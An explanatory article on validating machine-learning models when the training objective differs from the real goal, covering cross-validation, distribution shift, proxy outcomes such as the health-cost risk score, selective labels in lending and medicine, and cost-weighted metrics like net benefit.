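# Validation methods when a training objective diverges from the real-world goal

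## What does a validation score measure?

Machine learning fits models to recorded examples so that they can predict outcomes for new cases. A spam filter learns from labelled emails, and a hospital risk score is fitted to the records of past patients. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a chosen quantity, the training objective, as small or as large as possible. For a classifier, that quantity is usually a measure of error on the training examples. The developer then validates the trained model by scoring it on data not used in training, either to estimate how well it will perform or to choose between models.

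*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces the need for separate data to psychology in the early 1930s, when Larson noticed that a regression equation looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than it really is. The cause is overfitting. A flexible model fits accidents of its training sample, which do not recur, along with the lasting pattern. Held-out data reveal overfitting, but they cannot reveal a fault they share with the training data. Such faults are common. The recorded outcome may be only a proxy for the one that matters, the score may weight errors wrongly, or the records may come from different people than those the model will be used on.

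### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training set and compare them on the validation set. This step, called model selection, also covers choices such as model size and when to stop training. They use the test set to estimate the selected model's error.

The third part is necessary because choosing the model with the best score makes that score too optimistic. Suppose twenty models all have a true error rate of 10% and make unrelated mistakes. On 400 validation cases, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so the best of the twenty will typically show an error of about 7%, even though it is no better than the rest. Arlot and Celisse describe this bias in the score of a selected model, which simulations had already shown in 1974. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation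 is insufficient for model validation*, a report for the Australian defence department, describes it as information leaking from the test data into the model. A test set protects against this bias only while it isn't used to choose the model, and repeated use gradually weakens the protection.

### Cross-validation step by step

A single split works poorly when data are scarce, because the cases held back for scoring can't be used for training and a small validation set gives a noisy score. Cross-validation uses every case for both training and scoring. The common form is *k*-fold cross-validation.

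1. Shuffle the *n* cases and divide them into *k* equal parts, called folds. Five and ten are the usual numbers.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a model on all the others.
3. Score that model on the first fold, recording a loss for each case (for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one).
4. Do the same with each of the other folds, so that every case ends up with one loss, from a model that never saw it.
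5. Average the *n* losses.

In symbols, let $\hat f^{(-k(i))}$ be the model trained without the fold that contains case *i*, and let $\ell$ be the loss. The cross-validated error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{CV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-k(i))}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

With 1,000 cases and ten folds, each of ten models trains on 900 cases and is tested on the other 100. The developer then normally discards all ten and trains a final model on the full 1,000. With as many folds as cases, the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation and needs one round of training per case.

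None of the ten models is the one that goes into use, so it is not obvious whose error the average estimates. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) compared two candidates in *Cross-validation*. The first, which anyone about to deploy a model wants to know, is the error of the final model, fitted to this particular training set, on an endless supply of new cases. The second is the average error of the same method over many training sets of the same size from the same population. *Cross-validation* proves that the procedure estimates the second more closely for linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant size.

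In that setting, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the distances between the fitted line and the training outcomes, while the model's true error depends only on its coefficients. By a classical result, residuals and coefficients are independent once the inputs are fixed. Therefore, if a second team collected fresh outcomes for the same inputs and cross-validated on those, its cross-validated error would be as informative about the first team's model as the first team's own. The two errors nearly coincide when there are few features and many cases, but they differ noticeably when the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases.

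A second finding of Bates and colleagues matters more in practice because it affects the error bars. The usual confidence interval treats the *n* losses as independent, but each case helps train the models tested on the other folds, so the losses are correlated and the interval is too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. The paper proposes a nested form of cross-validation that estimates the variance directly but requires much more computation.

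*A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also treats cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy, but offers a way to estimate the error of a particular model. It combines two numbers. The first is the model's score on its own held-out set, which estimates the right quantity but is noisy. The second is the average score over many other random splits, which is steadier but estimates the performance of the strategy. The average gets more weight when models from different splits perform alike. On bike-rental data, with 80 training cases and 220 validation cases, the true squared error was 17,665. The combined estimate was off by 1,925 on average, slightly less than the 2,050 for the single split and 2,040 for cross-validation.

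### Is cross-validation the gold standard?

*Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2024) compares cross-validation with the practice it was meant to replace, scoring a model on its own training data, which the paper calls plug-in evaluation. It finds that *k*-fold cross-validation is no better for a wide range of models, judged by how fast the bias of the estimate shrinks as data accumulate and whether its confidence interval covers the true error as often as it should.

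Plug-in evaluation underestimates a model's error because it tests the model on its own training data, while cross-validation overestimates the error because it tests somewhat worse models, each trained on less data than the final one. For models that learn quickly, such as linear regression, both biases soon become negligible as the data grows. For models that learn slowly, such as random forests (averages of many decision trees), training on less data can distort the estimate more than testing on the training data does. In a simulated regression with 9,600 cases, 90% intervals for a random forest covered the true error 85% of the time with plug-in evaluation, 42% with five-fold cross-validation and 90% with leave-one-out.

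This does not make it safe to go back to training error. The theorems assume smooth, stable models, a fixed number of features and a sample that grows without limit. They describe how fast a bias shrinks, and a bias that shrinks quickly can still be large in a given sample. Cross-validation did better in one of the paper's own simulations, also with 9,600 cases, which used a nearest-neighbour method that averages over only a few similar past cases. The plug-in intervals never covered the true value, while those from five-fold cross-validation covered it 66% of the time. A model that copies the outcome of the single closest training case has a training error of zero, however badly it predicts new cases. Iyengar and colleagues also caution that their comparison concerns evaluating one model and may not carry over to choosing between models. They add that a pessimistic estimate may be better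 where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The score beside the goal

All of this concerns how accurately a procedure estimates error on new cases *from the same source*. The purpose of a model is usually something else, and it helps to write the two down side by side. Let *P* be the population behind the source data, on which the developer trains and validates, and *Q* the target population, on which the model will be used. Let *Y* be the recorded outcome and *Y\** the outcome that matters. Let $\ell$ be the loss in the validation score and *C* the real cost of each kind of error. For a model *f*, cross-validation estimates, with the reservations above,

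$$V(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\;\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)$$

while the goal is to make this expected cost small:

$$G(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\;C\big(f(X),Y^{*}\big)$$

Three symbols have changed, and each change is a place where score and goal can part.

The outcome used to validate a model may differ from the outcome of interest. Keevers gives the example of economic performance, which nobody can measure directly, so analysts use unemployment and gross domestic product instead. A model can predict such a proxy very well without predicting the outcome it stands for.

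One type of error may also do more harm than another, but plain accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as one error each. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, and found that most of the common metrics were rather insensitive to the type of error. Even the F1 score, a popular alternative to accuracy, stays the same if you swap the numbers of false alarms and missed cases.

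Hutchinson and colleagues found that test data mostly came from the same distribution as the training data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe a million-dollar 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. The people in the data had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. Hospital patients don't have to meet these conditions, so a winning model might mistake signs of another disease for cancer. Even when the test data represent the right population, weighting all cases equally makes the score most sensitive to failures on common cases and least sensitive to failures on rare ones, as *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) points out.

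Changing one symbol at a time splits the whole gap into three parts:

$$G(f)-V(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(f,Y^{*})-\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(f,Y)}_{\text{outcome}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P}\,C(f,Y^{*})-\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\ell(f,Y^{*})}_{\text{cost}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}\,C(f,Y^{*})-\mathbb{E}_{P}\,C(f,Y^{*})}_{\text{population}}$$

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, similarly broke down the gap in real data, with one term for each assumption that fails in use. The data came from a randomised trial in which people consulted a language model about a medical problem. The model named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete descriptions by doctors, but people who used it as an assistant did so 34% of the time. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients' own descriptions replaced the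 doctors', and to 64% when the exchange ran over several turns. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to what happens after the model has answered, chiefly that a person, not the model, makes the final decision. Better test questions could not have measured this part, which is about half of the total gap. The size of each part can depend on the order of the steps, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the same figures elsewhere.

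None of the three terms contains the sample size. More data from the same source may well improve the model, but it brings the cross-validated error closer only to *V(f)*, not to *G(f)*. Data from a second source are a better check, though Dockès and colleagues warn that separate studies often share a bias. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be missing from every dataset.

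### When the difference changes the choice

A gap between score and goal does not always matter. Someone who wants to know how often a model will fail needs *G(f)* itself. Someone choosing between two models needs only to know which is better, or, as Arlot and Celisse put it, the right sign for the difference between them. Write *D(f)* for the gap, *G(f)* − *V(f)*. Then for models A and B

$$G(A)-G(B)=\big(V(A)-V(B)\big)+\big(D(A)-D(B)\big)$$

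If the gap is the same for both models, the last bracket is zero and the ranking doesn't change. For example, if outcomes in the target population are harder to predict and this adds five points to every model's error, all the scores are wrong but still identify the better model. Doubling the penalty for every error also leaves the ranking unchanged.

Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, showed a cancellation of this kind in the noise of cross-validation. Wager simulated 1,000 samples of 1,600 cases each and fitted two methods to every sample, random forests and boosting (which adds up many small trees in sequence). Forests were clearly more accurate, but the two methods' cross-validated errors, plotted separately, were almost indistinguishable because most of their variation came from luck in the sample. Both methods were fitted to the same samples,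 so this luck cancelled out when their errors were compared, and cross-validation consistently picked forests. But Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, reviews exceptions in which standard cross-validation has a fixed chance of choosing a slightly overfitted model over the correct simpler one, however large the sample. Choosing the overfitted model reduces accuracy only slightly, since the two models predict almost equally well.

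Validation can favor the wrong model when the gap between validation score and real-world performance differs between the models by more than their scores do. Suppose the source data are 90% group 1 and 10% group 2, while the target population is split equally. Model A is excellent on group 1 and poor on group 2, and model B performs more evenly across the two groups.

| | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Validation (90/10) | Target (50/50) |
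|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 40% | 7.6% | 22% |
| Model B | 7% | 15% | 7.8% | 11% |

A's validation error is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6%, and B's is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.8%. Anyone going by the score picks A, which then makes twice as many errors as B in use. From validation to use, the error rate rises by 14.4 points for A and 3.2 for B, a difference of 11.2 points, which is much larger than A's 0.2-point lead in validation.

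The ranking reverses well before the two groups are equal in size. The models tie when group 2 makes up 3/28 of the population, or 10.7%, so a rise of less than one percentage point in its share is enough to put B ahead. A larger validation set with the old mix would only make the developer more confident in the wrong model. With 1,000 cases, A makes 76 errors and B makes 78, which is clearly too close to call, and a careful developer might look further. With a million cases, the counts are 76,000 and 78,000, and the evidence for A looks overwhelming. If the developer knows the new mix, reweighting the validation cases to match it would put B ahead.

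### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the source data and the target population. In the example, only the proportions of the groups change, which is a subpopulation shift. Three other terms describe which part of the relationship between input *X* and outcome *Y* has changed.

- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs changes, but the relation of outcome to input, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same.
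- **Label shift**: the outcome rates change, as when a disease becomes more common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, so *P(X|Y)* is constant.
- **Concept shift**: the relation of outcome to input itself changes, so that the same input now calls for a different prediction.

How people enter a dataset can determine which of these occurs. Dockès and colleagues give the example of estimating a tumour's volume from a scan whose brightness also depends on the dose of a contrast agent. If staff discard noisy images, the mix of scans changes but a given scan still implies the same volume, which is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose are less likely to be in the data, a given brightness implies a different volume in the data than in the clinic, so the learned relation is wrong for the clinic's patients.

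Time can have the same effect. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity from the frequency of web searches, closely matched official US figures in 2007. Between 2009 and 2012 it got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong. Keevers notes that the exact cause is unclear, but the likely causes are changes in the search engine and in what people typed into it, all of which happened after the model passed its validation.

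## Why can a model validate well against the wrong outcome or the wrong costs?

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial risk-scoring tools to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used tool's scores for patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The developer had trained the tool to predict health care costs, and its cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients, but the hospital was using it to find people who were ill.

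### The health-cost study

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool took a patient's insurance claims from one year (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race) and predicted total medical spending in the next. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for enrolment in the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider whether the programme would help.

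Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score later have the same average outcome. The score was nearly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at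 the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. Low costs can therefore reflect either good health or poor access to care.

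Better prediction would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly bill, and Black patients' bills are $1,800 lower at the same level of illness. A White patient with 4 illnesses and a Black patient with 4.9 would both have bills of $8,000, so a model that predicted every bill to the dollar would give them the same score.

### Why no split of the cost data could reveal the fault

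Two hospitals could have identical claims records for different reasons. In the first, Black patients cost less because they are healthier. In the second, they cost less because they get less care than equally ill White patients. However the records were divided into folds, cross-validation would produce the same models and the same errors in both hospitals, but the score would be unfair only in the second. The validation error *V(f)* depends only on the inputs *X* and the recorded cost *Y*, while the outcome part of the gap also depends on need, *Y\**, which the claims do not record. Reporting the errors separately by race, the usual check for a failing subgroup, would not have exposed the fault either, because those would still have been errors in predicting cost.

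Measuring a second outcome on the same patients exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues then retrained the predictor on three different outcomes, using the same method and two-thirds of the data each time. On the remaining third, they calculated the share of all costs and illnesses accounted for by patients in the top 3% of each new score.

| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
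|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor does best on the outcome it was trained for, so the choice of validation outcome determines which one scores best. A developer who validates on total cost will pick the first. All three do reasonably well on every outcome, and the developer couldn't tell from the cost column that the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

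Cost was a defensible choice because saving money is one aim of these programmes. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. Counting illnesses instead does not fully solve the problem, because the hospital wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most and assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Only a trial of the programme could test that assumption.

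Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of the score. Their share would have been 26.9% if the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band.

Changing the label had a much larger effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that used the same inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost. That version reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

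### When nobody can observe the true outcome

Nobody can record "health need" directly, and the same is true of many other goals, so a model can't be validated directly against them. *Artificial or intelligent?*, an article on selecting medical students, describes the "criterion problem", which is that people do not agree on what makes a good doctor, so a model has no agreed outcome to learn. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that observational data alone can't reveal a biased label, because a difference between two groups may be real or may come from how the outcome was recorded. It adds that, under mild assumptions, comparing the label with other proxy outcomes can sometimes expose the bias.

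The health-cost study compares two proxies, since the number of chronic illnesses is itself only a proxy for need. The score was calibrated across race for cost but not for illness, so cost and the illness count can't both measure need equally well for Black and White patients. We can conclude this without observing need, but deciding which proxy is biased takes outside knowledge. Here, there was good reason to suspect cost. The illness count is also flawed, because it relies on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often get fewer of them. But if Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, the true gap is larger than 26.3%. An imperfect second outcome can therefore give a lower limit on the bias if we know the direction of its error.

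Agreement between two proxies is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. A developer might check a model of re-arrest against convictions, but both depend on where the police patrol. Biased outcome data also affects the choice of inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that developers should give a risk model all the data they have. If the police patrol some areas more heavily, adding a defendant's neighbourhood to the model will improve its prediction of arrests and raise its validation score. But it may make the model worse at predicting crime, because it raises the scores of people who are only more likely to be caught.

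Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of intelligence or depression. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami et al., 2022) applies the idea to prediction. The two parts that matter most here are convergent validity, which means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity, which means that it can be told apart from measures of different things. For example, it was hard to show discriminant validity for early tests of social intelligence because their results correlated highly with mental alertness.

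A child welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows how a second outcome can support the use of a proxy. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, as a proxy for whether the child will come to harm. Its evaluators found that children with high scores were also more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries later. This is stronger evidence than another welfare record would have been, because hospitals record injuries independently of the agency's decisions. Injury records still miss neglect that causes no injury.

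### Testing for an outcome the model should not predict

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. It requires at least one permissible outcome, a reasonable though imperfect proxy for the real goal, and one impermissible outcome that the model should not be predicting, such as race or a different illness. Let $L_{Y_j}$ be the model's loss on permissible outcome *j* and $L_{\tilde Y}$ its loss on the impermissible one. The model has the desired property, which Coston calls loss discriminance, if

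$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\tilde Y}]>\mathbb{E}[L_{Y_j}]\quad\text{for every } j$$

The model may predict the impermissible outcome to some extent, as long as it predicts every permissible outcome better. For instance, race and exam results are correlated in a society with unequal schools, so even a valid model of exam results will carry some information about race.

1. Set aside some data for calibration. For each outcome separately, fit a curve that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome (Platt scaling).
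2. On the evaluation data, compute every person's loss for each outcome from these probabilities.
3. With a single permissible outcome, subtract its loss from the impermissible loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be positive.
4. With several permissible outcomes, rank the losses within each person from smallest to largest and average the rank of the impermissible one. Compare that average with the averages obtained by shuffling each person's losses among the outcomes at random.
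5. If the impermissible losses are larger than chance would explain, the result is "discriminant". Otherwise it is "indiscriminant", which leaves the question open.

The test limits the probability of passing a model that lacks the property, usually to 5%, but not the probability of failing a model that has it, which can easily happen with a small sample. A developer who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes must apply a stricter threshold, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

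Coston applied the test to a logistic regression that used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a law student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which, compared with the three permissible outcomes, was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained with a technique meant to remove information about race, did not pass for race either. Without the calibration step, both models would have appeared to pass.

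However, calibration does not make losses comparable between common and rare outcomes. In these data, 93% of people were White, so a calibrated score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being White, for an average log loss of 0.25. If the score also had no information about grades, it would give everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades, for a loss of 0.69. Race could therefore have a lower loss than grades for most students even if the model carried no information about race. Dividing each loss by the loss of the corresponding constant prediction would remove this advantage.

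Other evidence supports Coston's concern about the logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for first-year grades. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and it does not depend on how common an outcome is. The case against the second model is weaker, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the permissible outcomes (0.14 to 0.21).

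Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. Coston took re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome, and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. The score did not pass for age, where the p-value was close to 1, or for race, where it was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025 that applies when two tests share a 5% error rate. Coston warns that the test can't establish that COMPAS merely identifies young or Black defendants. A pass would also have proved little, because re-arrest may be a poor measure of crime even if a model predicts re-arrest better than it predicts race.

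The test also covers only the alternatives that someone thinks to name. The health-cost score carried little information about race, since Black patients had an average percentile of 52 and White patients 50. But Black and White patients with the same score had different levels of illness. A test with race as the impermissible outcome might well have missed this. A test with cost as the impermissible outcome and illness as the permissible one might have caught it, but only a developer who already doubted cost as a measure of illness would have run it.

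### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Another weakness of the COMPAS data, which Coston acknowledges, is that they cover only defendants who had the opportunity to reoffend, while courts use such scores for everyone, including people they go on to detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, in which a past decision determines whose outcome we see. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans, and a hospital confirms a diagnosis only in patients doctors choose to test.

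D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could easily check a model that was stricter than its loan officers, because it had repayment records for the people the model would have refused. It couldn't check a more lenient model, because it had no repayment records for the additional people that model would have approved.

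An invented example shows how badly validation can mislead. A lender has 1,000 past applications, half of them strong on paper and half weak. Its loan officers approved all the strong ones, plus 100 of the weak ones after interviews that revealed something reassuring, such as a new job. The database has no record of what those interviews revealed.

| Application on paper | Decision | Applicants | Defaults if given a loan |
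|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Approved | 500 | 40 (8%) |
| Weak | Approved | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Weak | Refused | 400 | 160 (40%), never observed |

A model trained on the 600 approved loans predicts a default risk of 8% for strong applications and 10% for weak ones. Held-out loans confirm both figures. The lender then drops the interviews and approves every application with a predicted risk below 15%, which includes all of them. It expects 90 defaults for every 1,000 loans, but 210 borrowers default.

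Lenders can measure this error if they approve some applicants without using a score. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that 1,967 loans a German company granted this way had 1.7 times the default rate of its normally approved loans. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used randomly approved loans to check estimates of a credit model's performance. The AUC estimated from normally approved applicants was typically off by 0.123, a large error on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

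A model trained only on tested patients can rank untested patients in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The training patients had all undergone catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries, and the models predicted which of them would then receive a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the AUC was 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients have no such outcome, so Schubert and colleagues used serious cardiac events within 30 days instead. The AUC fell to between 0.381 and 0.478. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

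This happens because some heart disease leaves the ECG looking normal, and doctors rarely send a patient with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that sees only the ECG learns this link, which does not hold for untested patients. The change of outcome may explain part of the drop, but probably not the reversal. On the same untested patients and events, models trained on three types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, scored 0.310.

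### Remedies for missing outcomes

The average error over all applicants can't be computed from selective labels without further assumptions, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes. Every remedy therefore requires an assumption or new information.

A common approach uses approved cases to stand in for similar refused ones. In the loan example, only 100 of the 500 weak applications have outcomes, so each of those 100 counts five times. The estimated default rate is then (40 + 5 × 10)/1,000 = 9%, but the true rate is 21%. This reweighting fails because the officers acted on information that the database lacks. It gives the right answer only if approval is unrelated to repayment among applicants with the same recorded data ("missing at random") and every kind of applicant has some chance of approval ("overlap"). *Identification and Inference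 for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires both conditions for an exact result.

The second condition can fail even when the officers know nothing beyond the database, because if they have never approved a certain kind of applicant, there are no cases to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) likewise argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even without hidden information. In Kozodoi and colleagues' data, reweighting left the AUC estimate off by 0.128, no better than ignoring the refused applicants. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting prevented the reversal only when the weights used the hidden information as well as the model's inputs.

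Kozodoi and colleagues had much more success with a Bayesian method. They gave each refused applicant a provisional probability of default, which can come from the lender's existing score. They then repeatedly drew random outcomes from these probabilities and evaluated the model on approved and refused applicants together. This cut the error in the AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. The method needs provisional probabilities that are roughly right, although in simulations even poor ones gave better estimates than ignoring the refused applicants. The lender's approvals were also fully automated, so hidden information probably played little part in them. The estimates became less accurate in simulations where decisions relied on a hidden factor.

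When hidden information is likely, the data may support only a range of estimates. The 400 refused applicants in the example could have produced anywhere from 0 to 400 defaults, so the overall default rate lies between 5% and 45%. The width of that range, 40 points, is the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the new rule would accept. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows such ranges by limiting how much outcomes may differ between refused and approved people with the same recorded data. If the lender assumes that refused applicants default at least as often as similar approved ones, and at most 40 percentage points more often, the range becomes 9% to 25%.

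Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden information suggested that the credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to vanish, so readers can judge whether differences of that size are plausible. The limits can also come from outcomes that exist for everyone, such as defaults on other credit products or patients' later health, if they are related closely enough to the missing outcome.

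Another way to evaluate a model is to use differences between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a strict one releases 80. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and uses the model to pick the 10 riskiest for detention. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so evaluators can compare their failures with those of the 80 defendants the strict judge released. The method allows for hidden information, but it needs random assignment or something close to it. It also can't evaluate a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge.

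Expert judgment can sometimes supply missing labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga et al., 2021) proposes adding labels from cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. In simulations, combining these labels with recorded outcomes worked best in all cases but one, a known failure mode of the method. Agreement is weak evidence if the experts share a bias. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It keeps the standard measures for patients with a known outcome and uses experts' estimates for the rest.

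A decision may also change the outcome. When a child welfare agency investigates a family and provides support, a child who was at high risk may come to no harm. The records then show a good outcome, and a model trained on them will rate similar families as safe. Coston and colleagues warn that such a model will screen out families who would benefit from an investigation. The model should instead predict what would happen if the agency took no action. Estimating this as a single value requires data on everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Without those data, evaluators can estimate a range, as Rambachan and colleagues do.

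### Pricing the errors

A model validated against the right outcome, recorded for everyone, can still score best on a metric that weights errors wrongly. Plain accuracy counts all errors equally, but D'Amour notes that in lending, a bad loan costs the lender money while a mistaken refusal hurts the applicant.

Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, builds the difference into the score. It starts from the risk *p* at which a doctor or patient would just decide to act. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* the harm of treating someone who is not. Treating a person whose risk is exactly *p* brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. At the point of indifference, the two are equal, so

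$$\frac{H}{B}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Someone who would act at a risk of 10% is therefore treating one false alarm as one-ninth as bad as one missed illness. With TP for the ill people the model flags (true positives), FP for the healthy people it flags (false positives) and *n* for everyone tested, the net benefit is

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

As *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) explains, this needs only the relative value of benefit and harm, not a separate value for each possible result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are ill and *p* = 10%.

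| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 | 94% | 0.058 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 | 150 | 84% | 0.073 |

A correctly classifies 60 ill and 880 healthy people, and B 90 and 750, so A's accuracy is ten points higher. Net benefit is 0.060 − 0.020/9 = 0.058 for A and 0.090 − 0.150/9 = 0.073 for B. B's result is worth as much as finding 73 ill people per 1,000 with no false alarms. B finds 30 more ill people than A but raises 130 more false alarms. Because nine false alarms count as much as one missed illness, those 130 cancel out about 14 of the 30.

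Comparing models by accuracy is equivalent to comparing their net benefit at a threshold of 50%. At *p* = 50%, the fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so net benefit becomes (TP − FP)/*n*. In this example that is 0.04 for A and −0.06 for B, which is each model's accuracy minus the 90% of people who are healthy. Choosing by accuracy therefore treats a false alarm as exactly as bad as a missed illness. The two models have equal net benefit at a threshold of 18.75%, with B better below it and A better above it.

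People will disagree about *p*, and it can reasonably differ from patient to patient. Decision curve analysis therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares the model with treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. In the example, treating everyone does too, since 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0.

A model can do worse than a simple policy such as treating everyone. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) evaluated a model that detects a heart valve defect in ultrasound images. The model did better than treating everyone at thresholds above about 23%, but slightly worse at lower thresholds, partly because the defect was common among the patients studied.

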